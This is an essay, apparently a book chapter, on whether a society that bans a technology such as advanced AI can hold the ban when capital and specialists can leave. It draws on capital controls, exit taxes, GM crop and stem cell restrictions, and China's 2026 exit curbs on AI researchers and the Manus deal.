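For much of European history most wealth was land, which nobody could carry out of a king's reach. Hirschman describes how eighteenth-century writers reacted when merchants began to hold wealth that could move. The French philosopher Montesquieu had high hopes for the bill of exchange, a written order that let a merchant pay in money in Paris and collect it in Amsterdam. He thought rulers would have to govern better, because a ruler who robbed merchants would soon find nothing left to take. Céline Spector points out that he was writing about persecuted Jews, who used these bills to put their wealth beyond the reach of violent rulers.

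Smith explains in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), why governments taxed capital so lightly. A tax collector can see a field, but can find out what a merchant owns only by an inquiry so intrusive that "no people could support" it, and the merchant can always move the money. Hamburg, however, had an unusual tax. Every year each inhabitant paid a quarter of one percent of everything he owned, on oath, without declaring the amount. People generally believed that the citizens paid honestly, which Smith attributed to their trust in the magistrates. Loyalty made inspectors unnecessary, though the rate was so low that few people had much reason to cheat.

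By 1978 Hirschman was less optimistic about movable wealth. Owners of capital often moved it because a government planned to tax their privileges or spread the gains from growth more evenly, not to escape robbery. They could make a reform expensive, or stop it, without persuading any voters. Hirschman thought the largest countries suffered least, because owners there felt they had nowhere else to go and had to argue their case in public. If so, the United States could impose a technology ban against its investors' wishes more easily than Denmark could.

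Whether capital flight over a ban is good depends on who chose the ban. If a dictator outlawed computers to keep foreign news out, capital flight would punish him, as Montesquieu hoped. But it could also let a few rich people overrule voters who outlawed a technology after years of open debate. Suppose that 5 percent of voters in the imagined country own half its financial wealth. If they move half of what they own, a quarter of the country's financial wealth leaves. They could do this without opposing the ban, since a fund manager who voted for it may still have a duty to buy shares wherever clients will earn most.

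### How controls work, and how people get round them

A government can control capital by forbidding transfers, capping them or requiring approval for each one. It can also make them more expensive, as Chile did from 1991 to 1998 by requiring anyone who borrowed abroad to leave 20 to 30 percent of the loan at the central bank without interest (Klein 2012, *Capital Controls*). On a loan of $1 million at 6 percent, a borrower with 30 percent on deposit paid $60,000 a year for the use of $700,000, an effective rate of 8.6 percent.

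Chile was trying to slow money coming in, but governments that want to keep money from going out often start with exporters, because they earn much of a country's foreign currency. Under a surrender requirement, a furniture maker who earns dollars abroad must sell them to the central bank at the official rate. Anyone else who wants dollars then has to ask the central bank, which can refuse. Japan went further in 1937 and made residents sell the foreign assets they already owned, as Bhargava, Bouis and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Controls in Times of Crisis*.

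The furniture maker can evade the rule by invoicing $10 million worth of chairs at $8 million and having the customer pay the other $2 million into a private account abroad. To catch this, customs officers need to know what the chairs are worth. After Argentina's government restricted transfers in 2001, savers used shares to move money out. Receipts for some Argentine companies' shares traded in New York, so a saver could buy the shares with pesos in Buenos Aires, swap them for receipts and sell the receipts for dollars. Savers got their money out of the country this way, though they lost a good deal of it in the process.

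How much it is worth losing depends on how long the money will stay abroad. Suppose savings earn 4 percent a year in the imagined country and 7 percent next door, where the technology has raised profits. A saver who loses a share e of the money on the way out is better off after T years if

(1 − e) × 1.07^T > 1.04^T.

Moving money abroad for one year is worthwhile only if evading the controls costs less than 3 percent of the sum. The cost can be almost 25 percent if the money stays abroad for ten years, and 57 percent if it stays for thirty. A cost of 10 percent will therefore deter someone who wants to move money for three years but not someone who wants to move it for four.

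Under a technology ban, the temptation to move money abroad lasts as long as returns are higher there, whereas in an ordinary currency crisis much of it passes once the currency has fallen. The more firmly people believe that the ban is permanent, the more they will pay to get their money out.

### What a floating currency can do instead

Economists often justify controls by the policy trilemma, which Klein and Shambaugh (2015), in *Rounding the Corners of the Policy Trilemma*, call a central result of international macroeconomics. A government can have at most two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital, and an interest rate of its own choosing. When investors can move money freely, they will hold both currencies only if

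home interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected yearly fall in the home currency.

If the government fixes the exchange rate and investors believe it will hold, the last term is zero and the two interest rates have to match. Suppose a boom pushes the neighbour's rate to 6 percent, while the imagined country's economy is sluggish and its central bank wants a rate of 3 percent. Savers sell the home currency, and the central bank has to buy it with foreign reserves until the reserves run out. To prevent that, the bank must raise its rate to 6 percent, let the currency fall, or block the transfers.

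A society that gives up a technology can set its own interest rate without capital controls if it lets its currency float. Klein and Shambaugh find that partial controls generally give a central bank no more freedom to set interest rates than open markets do, unless the controls are quite extensive, but that some exchange-rate flexibility does help.

Letting the currency float limits the damage from capital flight but doesn't prevent it. To buy foreign assets, residents need foreign currency, which has to come from exports, foreigners investing in the country, or reserves. If everybody tries to send money out at once, the currency falls until cheaper exports bring in enough foreign currency to cover the outflow. The factories stay where they are, but the country loses some new investment and its people pay more for imports.

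A country that bans a technology only for its own protection also benefits from letting capital leave, because its people can own shares in the foreign firms that use the technology. If households hold financial wealth worth four years' income and put half of it abroad, where it earns 3 percentage points more, their income rises by 6 percent. Emigrants could own the same shares, so this would not make leaving less attractive, but it would reduce what the ban costs people who stay, a benefit they would lose under capital controls.

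If the ban aims to stop the technology everywhere, buying shares in foreign companies that develop it would finance the forbidden work. The government would then want to block those investments, as some governments now do with AI, but it would have little reason to block unrelated ones, such as a dentist buying a flat in Spain. Even if no capital could leave, the work could still move abroad, because the 200 specialists who cross the border can raise money from investors in the neighbouring country.

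### Long-standing controls hold better than sudden ones

Klein calls long-standing controls "walls" and temporary ones "gates". Walls should be harder to evade. The government has already paid for inspectors and reporting systems, and because the controls cover most kinds of asset, savers can't avoid them by switching from bonds to shares. People behind a wall also tend to have less experience of foreign markets and fewer skilled bankers to help them.

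Klein's own tests covered money coming into 44 countries between 1995 and 2010. Countries with walls had calmer financial markets and faster growth, but they were also much poorer, and most of the difference disappeared once Klein allowed for that. In a column also called *Capital controls*, Klein describes how Brazil tried to hold its currency down by taxing foreign purchases of its shares at 2 percent in 2009 and raising the tax to 6 percent a year later. The real kept rising, much like the Chilean peso, although Chile had no such tax.

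Bhargava and colleagues provide better evidence on outflows. They studied 27 countries that had at least one financial crisis between 1995 and 2017. Countries that already had extensive controls when a crisis began suffered a smaller drop in capital flows. The researchers detected no effect from controls that governments introduced during a crisis. This may be partly because governments tend to restrict outflows when panic is at its worst, and nobody can observe how much capital would have left otherwise.

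*Effectiveness of Capital Outflow Restrictions* (2014), an International Monetary Fund study of 37 emerging economies, found that tighter limits reduced net outflows if a country had a strong economy, good institutions or fairly comprehensive existing restrictions. In countries with none of these, tightening failed because foreigners stopped bringing money in. Investors who fear being locked in will stay away, so a country that restricts outflows can lose as much in new investment as it keeps in existing capital.

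A lasting ban on a technology calls for lasting capital controls, set up before many people want to move their money. A society that can give up a powerful technology is probably rich and has good institutions, which helps it enforce the controls. But it probably also has plenty of bankers and lawyers who know how to move money. John Maynard Keynes and the American official Harry Dexter White wanted governments to control capital in both the sending and the receiving country, an idea that Ghosh, Qureshi and Sugawara (2017) revisit in *Regulating Capital Flows at Both Ends*. But a neighbour that profits from the society's savings would have little reason to help.

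The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has become more tolerant of capital controls, though hardly of this kind. In the 2012 summing-up of its "institutional view", the IMF rejected the presumption that full openness to capital flows suits every country at all times. Most of its directors thought governments should generally restrict outflows only during or just before a crisis, alongside sound economic policies, and lift the limits when the pressure eased.

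The IMF revised this view in 2022. According to *Executive Board Concludes the Review of the Institutional View* (2022), governments may now sometimes limit foreign borrowing before a surge of money arrives. The advice on outflows did not change. The board left some subjects for later research, including controls with social or political aims and limits on outflows outside a crisis. A permanent limit on outflows to protect a technology ban would fall into both categories. A government could present it as a national-security measure, which the IMF now exempts from its usual assessment, but many directors warned against misuse of that exemption.

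### Britain, Iceland and China

Britain limited how much money people could move abroad for forty years. The government imposed exchange controls when war broke out in September 1939, Parliament gave them a peacetime legal basis in 1947, and Margaret Thatcher's government abolished them in October 1979. Most people noticed the controls when they went on holiday. From late 1966 to the end of 1969, a traveller could take only £50 a year in foreign currency outside the sterling area, a group of countries whose money was tied to the pound. That was about two and a half weeks' pay for a male manual worker, and bank clerks recorded the sum in the back of the traveller's passport. Investors who wanted American shares had to buy dollars from a limited pool, often at a large premium.

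Despite the controls, Britain had to devalue the pound in 1949 and again in 1967. Importers who expected a devaluation could legally put pressure on the currency by paying their foreign bills early, and exporters could do the same by letting foreign customers pay late. Yet the controls held back long-term investment abroad, since British pension funds and insurers bought far more foreign shares once they were free to.

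Iceland brought in its controls in November 2008, a month after its three main banks collapsed. The banks' assets had grown to about ten times the country's annual output. The government locked foreign investors' money in Icelandic accounts and restricted what residents could invest or lend abroad. An Icelander who wanted foreign cash for a holiday had to show the bank a ticket. Officials presented the controls as temporary, but they lasted until March 2017. Bhargava and colleagues find that many controls that governments describe as temporary stay in place long after the crisis.

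One reason for the delay was that foreign creditors of the failed banks held claims large enough to sink the currency if they all sold at once. In 2015 the government threatened the banks' estates with a 39 percent tax, and the creditors agreed to give up a large part of their Icelandic assets in exchange for permission to take out the rest. Economists who have studied the case argue that the controls were painful but necessary for the recovery. People remained free to leave, and in 2009 about 4,800 more left Iceland than arrived, around 1.5 percent of the population. A country can therefore restrict the movement of money without restricting the movement of people, but controls on money don't stop people from leaving.

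In China each resident may buy $50,000 of foreign currency a year. *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026) reports that buyers must declare a purpose and may not use the money for foreign property or shares. If all 1.4 billion residents used their full quota, $70 trillion would leave, more than three times the country's annual output. The quota therefore restricts only people with a lot of money to move, and they can borrow other people's quotas. A family would need twenty people's quotas to buy a million-dollar house in Vancouver.

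The system came under heavy pressure in 2015, when a small devaluation in August made savers fear a larger one. China's foreign reserves fell by $513 billion that year and by another $320 billion in 2016, to about $3 trillion, though part of the fall came from changes in exchange rates. Officials kept the quota unchanged but had banks question customers more closely and, from late 2016, blocked many companies from buying foreign hotels, cinemas and football clubs. Companies' non-financial direct investment abroad dropped by 29 percent in 2017, and the reserves stopped falling. This fits the finding that tighter limits work best where extensive ones already exist.

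People have kept finding other ways to move money out of China. A customer can pay an underground banker in renminbi inside China, and a partner abroad then pays out dollars, so the customer's own money never crosses the border. These transfers often use digital currencies, and in February 2026 Chinese regulators extended their ban on cryptocurrency to cover more of this business. State-backed projects, meanwhile, get approval to invest abroad much more easily than private ones.

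Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that about $1 trillion left China in 2025, the most since its records began in 2006, as Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*. In the same year, China sold nearly $1.2 trillion more in goods than it bought. When a country runs such a surplus, its firms and households end up with more assets abroad unless its central bank buys all the foreign currency. Much of the record outflow could therefore reflect the record surplus, and some of it was legal, so the outflow alone does not prove that the controls have failed.

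### Was Hayek right about exchange control?

Hayek calls state control of foreign exchange "the decisive advance on the path to totalitarianism" in a footnote to *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He thought most people would be indifferent to it because it seems to affect only bankers. But people who need official approval to get foreign money also need it to travel abroad or buy foreign books and newspapers, which gives the government control over opinion. Hayek saw this as "the final suppression of all means of escape" for everybody, not just the rich.

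Keynes had taken the opposite view in a 1933 speech in Dublin. Klein quotes him as saying that ideas, art and travel should be international, but "above all, let finance be national". Keynes assumed that a government could restrict finance without restricting the rest, which Hayek denied.

Britain's experience supports Hayek on travel. Controls meant to save dollars led to clerks writing in people's passports. The Cato Institute makes the same point about much of Europe after the war. But control of opinion didn't follow. Britons could still buy foreign newspapers, and under exchange control they voted governments out of office in 1945, 1951, 1964, 1970, 1974 and 1979. Sweden kept controls until 1989 and Norway until 1990, and neither came close to totalitarian rule. If exchange control were a decisive step towards it, at least some of these countries should have moved closer to it in forty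 or fifty years.

These democracies had an advantage that a society giving up a technology alone would lack. The postwar international monetary system relied on widespread capital controls, so British savers had few open markets to move their money to, and the government could be fairly relaxed about evasion. A country that restricted capital alone, next to a neighbour with much higher returns, might have to search more luggage and open more post. The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero told the broadcaster DW that Chinese officials are now "squeezing the people and agents that money usually travels with". Hayek feared that controls on money would spread to people in this way, but the Communist Party had held sole power for decades before the squeeze began.

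Hayek wrote that most continental countries had learned this lesson from experience, and Germany fits his account best. It imposed exchange controls in the summer of 1931, during a banking crisis, and Hitler came to power eighteen months later. Mass unemployment helped cause both, so the order of events doesn't show that the controls led to the dictatorship. But the controls gave the dictatorship a ready-made way to rob people who wanted to leave.

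### The flight tax of 1931

In December 1931 the government of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning issued an emergency decree against rich Germans who were moving abroad to escape the Depression and its taxes. Emigrants with more than 200,000 marks or an income above 20,000 had to pay a quarter of everything they owned. The decree was due to expire at the end of 1932 and brought in only about a million marks in its first full year.

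The Nazis kept the tax and lowered its wealth threshold to 50,000 marks in 1934. By then most of the people paying it were Jews fleeing persecution. Revenue reached 342 million marks in the financial year 1938–39.

Currency controls took much of what was left, closing the route that Montesquieu praised. An emigrant's remaining money went into a blocked account, and the state bank that exchanged it for foreign currency kept 20 percent in early 1934 and 90 percent by mid-1938. By then, a family with 100,000 marks paid 25,000 in flight tax and got foreign currency worth about 7,500 marks for the rest. Other countries often demanded proof that refugees could support themselves, so losing their money left many people unable to escape.

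The Nazis would surely have plundered Jewish emigrants without Brüning's decree, and they did so in many other ways. But the tax offices, forms and procedures already existed, so the new government had to change little besides a threshold. A restraining society that introduced a similar tax would have to consider who might inherit it. It would be unwise to rely on an expiry date, since the one in the 1931 decree did not hold.

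### Exit taxes today

Modern democracies also tax people who leave, but their exit taxes generally apply only to unsold gains, not to everything a person owns.

| Tax | Who may owe it | What the state taxes | When payment is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| German flight tax, 1931 | Residents with over 200,000 marks or a high income | Everything they own, at 25% | On leaving |
| Germany today | Long-term residents who own at least 1% of a company | The gain in their shares, and since 2025 in large fund holdings | At once, or over seven years with security |
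| Norway today | Residents with large unsold gains in shares | The gain above 3 million kroner, at nearly 38% | Within twelve years |
| United States today | People who give up citizenship or a long-held green card, mostly with $2 million or more | The gain in most of their assets above roughly $900,000 | With that year's tax, or later with security and interest |

Germany introduced its exit tax in 1972, after the department-store owner Helmut Horten had moved to Switzerland and sold his company with hardly any tax on the gain. Norway used to cancel the tax for emigrants who kept their shares for five years. It ended that rule in November 2022, a year when unusually many rich Norwegians left for Switzerland, and it has set a payment deadline for people who have left since March 2024. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so its exit tax applies to them only when they stop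 being citizens.

Suppose a founder in the imagined country bought shares for $1 million that are now worth $10 million. A flight tax like that of 1931 would take $2.5 million. An exit tax of 30 percent on the gain would take slightly more, $2.7 million, but the founder would have owed the same amount after selling the shares at home. The exit tax therefore removes a tax advantage of leaving rather than penalizing departure, as the flight tax does. The founder's main problem is raising the cash before selling any shares, especially if they later lose value. Letting the founder pay in twelve yearly instalments without interest, as Norway does, mostly solves that problem.

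For that reason, an exit tax protects revenue better than it keeps people at home. It stops the founder from moving just before a sale to save tax, but someone who leaves for better work abroad loses little by it. A nurse or a young engineer with no shares pays nothing, and taxing emigrants' skills would be much more intrusive.

An exit tax is least effective against the people a technology ban is most likely to drive out. Before the ban, a founder whose company makes the technology may have shares worth millions and would owe a large tax on leaving. After the ban, the shares may be worth almost nothing unless a foreign firm will buy the company. The founder can then emigrate without owing any exit tax and restart the business in a neighbouring country.

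## Technology bans in countries people are free to leave

Several democracies have restricted a technology since the 1990s while leaving everyone free to emigrate. If such bans could last only where leaving is restricted, each of these countries would eventually have had to either give up its ban or restrict emigration. None restricted emigration, but some later loosened their bans, so it matters whether departures caused them to do so.

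### Modified crops and one company's move

The European Union restricts genetically modified (GM) crops without banning them outright. Companies need its approval to sell the seed, and since the late 1990s it has approved almost nothing for planting. For years the only GM crop on European farms has been an insect-resistant maize, grown mostly in Spain. Since 2015 member states have also been able to forbid farmers to grow a crop that the EU has approved, and more than half have used this power against the maize.

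The best-known departure came in January 2012, when the German chemical company BASF said it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology division from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped developing crops meant only for Europe. Alberta Farmer Express' *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas* (2012) quotes the company blaming a "lack of acceptance" in many parts of Europe. The crops BASF gave up included several starch potatoes, a blight-resistant potato and a wheat resistant to fungal disease, according to a list reprinted by the campaign group GMWatch.

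BASF planned to close sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). Around 140 European jobs moved or disappeared. But the company kept its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin and said it would strengthen them.

The American site gained more jobs than Europe lost, though not only because of the move. A month later, when the site had about 780 staff, BASF (2012) announced a $33 million expansion there. By September 2013 it had about 950 staff (BASF, 2013). BASF's plant scientists had worked there since 1998, and the site also housed insecticide research and the company's North American pesticide business, so nobody can tell how many of the 170 extra jobs had to do with European crop rules.

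BASF mainly moved closer to its customers, since farmers in North and South America were buying GM seed and European farmers were not. The move did not weaken Europe's restrictions, which were meant only to keep the crops out of European fields. It may even have helped preserve them, because a company that gives up on a market lobbies less to open it.

The restrictions on older GM crops have lasted more than 25 years. The EU has loosened its rules only for newer methods, such as gene editing, that change a plant's own DNA more precisely. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation the EU adopted on 17 June 2026. Plants with small changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will go through a simplified procedure. Plants with larger changes stay under the GM rules, and gene-edited farm animals still have no approval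 route of their own.

The Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides not qualify for the simplified procedure. Most GM crops grown in the Americas have one or both of these traits. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), so European farmers will have to wait until at least 2028.

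### Where the stem cell scientists went

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and researchers normally destroy an embryo a few days old to obtain them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (self-renewing cultures). Scientists could still use newer lines if somebody else paid, but federal money supports most basic biomedical research at American universities (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Bush had spoken of more than sixty eligible lines, but five years later there were 21.

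Politicians worried that scientists would leave. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem cell researcher, moved from San Francisco to Britain in 2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and he blamed political uncertainty.

In autumn 2005 Levine surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes and got 365 usable answers. About 34 percent of laboratory heads said they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 percent in less controversial fields. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. In another article based on these surveys, excerpted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), Levine found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as others to have received a foreign job offer in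 the past year.

However, scientists who received job offers did not necessarily move. Stem cell research was also a fashionable field, so universities abroad might have recruited Americans whatever Bush had done. Only about a third of the scientists Levine contacted gave usable answers, and those who were angry about the policy or already looking for a job may have been more likely to reply.

The addresses on scientists' papers show where they moved. Among life scientists who changed city, those who worked on human embryonic stem cells became more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and it soon reversed. In November 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, which gave scientists in other states an alternative to moving abroad. Among the stem cell scientists who moved, the share who chose California rose from 5 percent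 in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, before falling back to the usual 7 percent.

Permissive laws abroad attracted American scientists, but ties to a country mattered too. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, a later study by Levine, found that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

The research itself suffered for a while. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how often later American and foreign papers cited the field's main early papers. They compared these counts with those for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, discovered at about the same time, that Bush's policy did not affect. If, for example, American citations doubled for RNA interference but rose by only a quarter for stem cells, stem cell research would be 37.5 percent below the level it would have reached by keeping pace.

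The full comparison, which also allows for trends abroad, put American output 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities found other money and recovered almost completely. Americans' output of papers with foreign coauthors also fell less than their output of papers without them. Some of the restricted work could therefore move abroad while the American scientists stayed at home.

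Medical procedures can move in a similar way. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to make heritable changes to human embryos. In 2016 John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, announced the birth of a boy from an egg that combined the mother's DNA with a donor's mitochondria. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a few genes. Zhang's team had carried out the final step in Mexico. Nobody had to emigrate, so an exit tax or a ban on emigration would have made no difference. Bans on reproductive cloning are a poorer test of whether procedures move abroad, since nobody has shown that cloning works in humans.

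### Punishing citizens for what they do abroad

A state normally punishes only what people do on its territory. To stop trips like Zhang's, it can make it a crime for its citizens or residents to engage in the banned practice abroad, or to help with it from home. People can still leave, but they risk prosecution when they come back.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 forbids research that destroys embryos, and forbids anyone in Germany to help with such research abroad. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 required researchers to get a permit to import or use embryonic stem cells obtained abroad, and allowed permits only for cells obtained before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to ensure that nobody abroad would destroy an embryo to supply a German laboratory. Using the cells without a permit could lead to three years in prison.

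The act did not make clear whether it covered cells in other countries. Taupitz (2009), in *Das Stammzellgesetz vom 28.6.2002 und seine Änderung vom 14.8.2008*, explains that this put scientists at considerable risk whenever they worked with foreign colleagues. For example, if a biologist in Bonn advised a colleague in Stockholm who was working on cells from 2004, German prosecutors could have treated the biologist as an accomplice to a crime, even though the colleague's work was legal in Sweden.

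Most German professors are civil servants, and German law can hold officials responsible for what they do outside the country. So a professor might have risked prosecution for using the cells on a research visit abroad. The biologists' association VBIO complained that not even constitutional lawyers could say when a stem cell researcher was committing a crime.

In 2008 parliament moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the act to cells inside Germany. The explanatory notes to the bill, published by the Bundestag (2008), leave the older act's ban on helping to destroy embryos in force:

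| What a scientist in Germany does | From 2002 | Since the 2008 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Imports or uses the cells in Germany without a permit | A crime | A crime |
| Helps a foreign colleague who uses newer cells legally | Possibly a crime | Not a crime under the Stem Cell Act |
| Helps someone abroad destroy embryos to obtain cells | A crime | A crime |

The permit system was still running in November 2025, when the federal government sent parliament its eleventh report on it (Bundesregierung, 2025). There seem to have been few prosecutions, if any. The law probably worked mostly through permits and scientists' fear of breaking it.

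Italy, by contrast, has extended its surrogacy ban to citizens who go abroad. In surrogacy, a woman carries a child for other people after fertilisation in a laboratory. Italy banned the practice at home in 2004, with penalties of up to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. By a common estimate, about 250 couples a year then went to countries that allowed it. A law that took effect in December 2024 applies the same penalties to Italian citizens who use surrogacy abroad.

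Italy's 2024 law against surrogacy abroad is hard to enforce. The evidence is in a foreign clinic, in a country that may regard the arrangement as legal, and the couple comes home with a valid foreign birth certificate. Two men who return with a newborn are much easier to detect than a man and a woman. NT+ Diritto's *Non può essere negato il differimento di pena alla madre* reports an Italian ruling that courts may not refuse to postpone a mother's sentence merely because they suspect that her child's foreign birth certificate conceals a surrogacy. That ruling did not test the 2024 law. Reports of convictions are hard to find, but the courts have had little time. A child conceived after the law took effect could not have been born much before September 2025.

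A heavy penalty deters people only if they think they might be caught. If one couple in a hundred is convicted, the minimum fine costs a couple €6,000 on average, much less than surrogacy abroad costs. If one in ten is convicted, the average rises to €60,000. People may fear prison, or trouble over who counts as the child's legal parent, more than the fine.

These laws work best against people who plan to come home. In the imagined country, such a law could stop the 200 specialists from working for a foreign laboratory by video call or flying over for a week each month. It would have much less effect on a specialist who emigrated for good, and it might lead someone who had planned to commute to emigrate instead. It may also hamper those who stay, since the old wording of Germany's law discouraged even legal work with foreigners.

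### Why so few people left

Perhaps these technologies mattered too little to people's incomes to make them leave. Farming makes up a little over 1 percent of the EU's economy. If better seeds raised the value of everything it produces by 10 percent, someone earning €30,000 a year would gain about €40, too little to justify emigrating. Stem cell research had produced hardly any treatments by 2009, let alone higher wages. This is enough to explain why the general public stayed, but not why specialists did, since a ban could end their careers even if it didn't lower anyone else's income.

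There were also very few specialists. Levine tried to list every active stem cell scientist at American universities and non-profit institutes and found 1,033, or three to four for every million Americans. Even if they had all left, the change would have been too small to notice in population figures. So the absence of a mass exit is weak evidence that a ban does not drive people away. Most of these scientists stayed, which is more informative.

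Stem cell researchers had several reasons to stay. When Levine asked laboratory heads what would matter most in a decision to move, 37 percent chose the strength of their network of collaborators and only 15 percent chose state funding. Many could also switch to adult stem cells, which the government still funded, without starting again. Similarly, a BASF plant breeder could stay in Ghent and work on a crop for Brazil.

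Imports helped too. The EU buys about thirty million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year for animal feed, most of it from GM plants. Danish pig farmers therefore get much of the benefit of GM soy, even though no Danish farmer grows it. An expert statement to the Bundestag made a similar point about fertility treatment, which is legal in Germany but became possible only through foreign embryo research that Germany disapproves of.

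Germany also restricted imports through its Stem Cell Act. The permitted cells became fewer and less useful, while laboratories elsewhere produced several hundred new lines. According to Taupitz, German researchers were increasingly cut off from developments abroad. The resulting pressure led parliament to change the cutoff date for permitted cells after six years. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that access to foreign products makes restraint easier to tolerate.

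### A technology that most industries use

Steam engines, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries use them, they keep improving, and they make other inventions possible. A country that gave one up could not count on the conditions that made the crop and stem cell restrictions easy to bear.

If a country banned a general-purpose technology, its income could fall further behind other countries' every year, which would give the general public a reason to leave. Many more people would also have skills worth more abroad than under a stem cell ban, which affects a few hundred. If two in five of the imagined country's five million taxpayers could earn much more by using the technology next door, two million people would have this motive to leave. Changing fields would not help them much, because nearly every field would use the technology.

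Imports would still provide part of the benefit. Suppose the technology makes everything in the neighbouring country 30 percent cheaper relative to wages, and households in the imagined country spend half their money on things they can import from there. They would save 15 percent, half as much as the neighbours. The other half of their money goes on things like haircuts, schooling and hospital care, which they mostly have to buy at home. The country would also need to export enough to pay for its imports, which might be difficult for firms that could not use the technology.

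Much depends on whether a ban covers using the technology or only developing it. A country that stopped making computers but kept buying them would lose some engineers and keep most of the benefit. This distinction is harder to maintain for software, because customers can use a foreign program over the internet without importing anything a customs officer could inspect.

A legislature can also ban one part of a general-purpose technology, as the EU has done by treating plants with small and large genetic changes differently. A ban on only the most capable AI systems would be similar. Such a ban might cause as little emigration as the stem cell limits did if the systems still allowed provided most of the economic gains, but its effect could be closer to that of giving up electricity if most of the gains came from the banned systems.

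No open country in modern times has given up a general-purpose technology that its neighbours kept, so nobody has observed how many people would leave.

### Bans that changed from within

Domestic politics did much more than emigration to weaken these restrictions. By October 2006 five American states had promised money for stem cell research. Congress passed a bill to widen federal funding that year, and Bush vetoed it. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, less than two months after taking office. The debate included both the fear of losing scientists and the hope of attracting them. A study commissioned by supporters of California's measure predicted that the state would gain at least $6.4 billion from it. States were competing for the same few scientists, so being able to leave gave those scientists more influence than their votes could have, even though few left the country.

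In Europe, the pressure for looser crop rules came largely from farmers and food companies that stayed there. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty of their organisations welcomed the 2026 regulation, which followed more than eight years of negotiation. The Parliament's chief negotiator called the regulation a victory for innovation and competitiveness. Companies outside the EU were already selling or testing low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize, and European farmers wanted such crops. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

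Voters and legislators can also tighten a ban, as Italy did twenty years after it first outlawed surrogacy. But in the American, German and European cases, people at home saw what foreigners were doing and argued for changing the rules. Falling behind other countries can therefore end a ban even if no people or money leave. A closed border would not have saved Bush's funding limits or Europe's strict rules on gene-edited plants, because most of the people who wanted to change them had no plans to leave.

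## Exit controls on AI researchers, firms and money in 2026

China now stops some of the people who build its AI systems from leaving. None of the countries that restricted crops, stem cells or surrogacy did this to their specialists. China's government wants more AI rather than to give it up, and it restricts exit to keep know-how away from foreign rivals, above all the United States.

Some of these measures are published law, while others have come to light only through journalists' unnamed sources:

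| Date in 2026 | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From early in the year | Leading AI staff at some private firms need approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |
| March | Officials bar two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving | Unnamed sources |
| April | Regulations on supply chains and on foreign jurisdiction add grounds for exit bans | Published law |
| 27 April | The planning agency orders Meta's purchase of Manus undone | Official notice |
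| 1 July | Rules on investment abroad restrict sending technical staff | Published law |
| 15 September | Border rules allow exit bans for breaches of technology export rules | Published law |
| 28 September | Some AI and chip executives' families need approval too | Unnamed sources |
| October | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Official draft |

### Travel approval and the Manus case

In May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require leading AI staff at private firms to get approval before going abroad. The firms included the online retailer Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, the requirement covers founders and executives as well as researchers.

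State employees have been subject to such rules for much longer. Nye and Sun describe the procedure using internal documents from a ministry, a provincial department and a university. The personnel office keeps the employee's passport and must approve each trip and any change to the itinerary. Some offices also ask for a colleague to act as guarantor.

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The company began in China and moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in mid-2025. The American company Meta then bought it for $2 billion.

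In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry said it had no information about the matter.

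On 27 April the commission formally prohibited the purchase and told the companies to cancel it, according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). The notice gave no reasons beyond a reference to laws and regulations, and the commission did not cite any entry on China's list of restricted technologies. Nye and Sun call the decision the first publicly announced refusal since China set up this kind of security review in 2011. By September the founding team was running Manus independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

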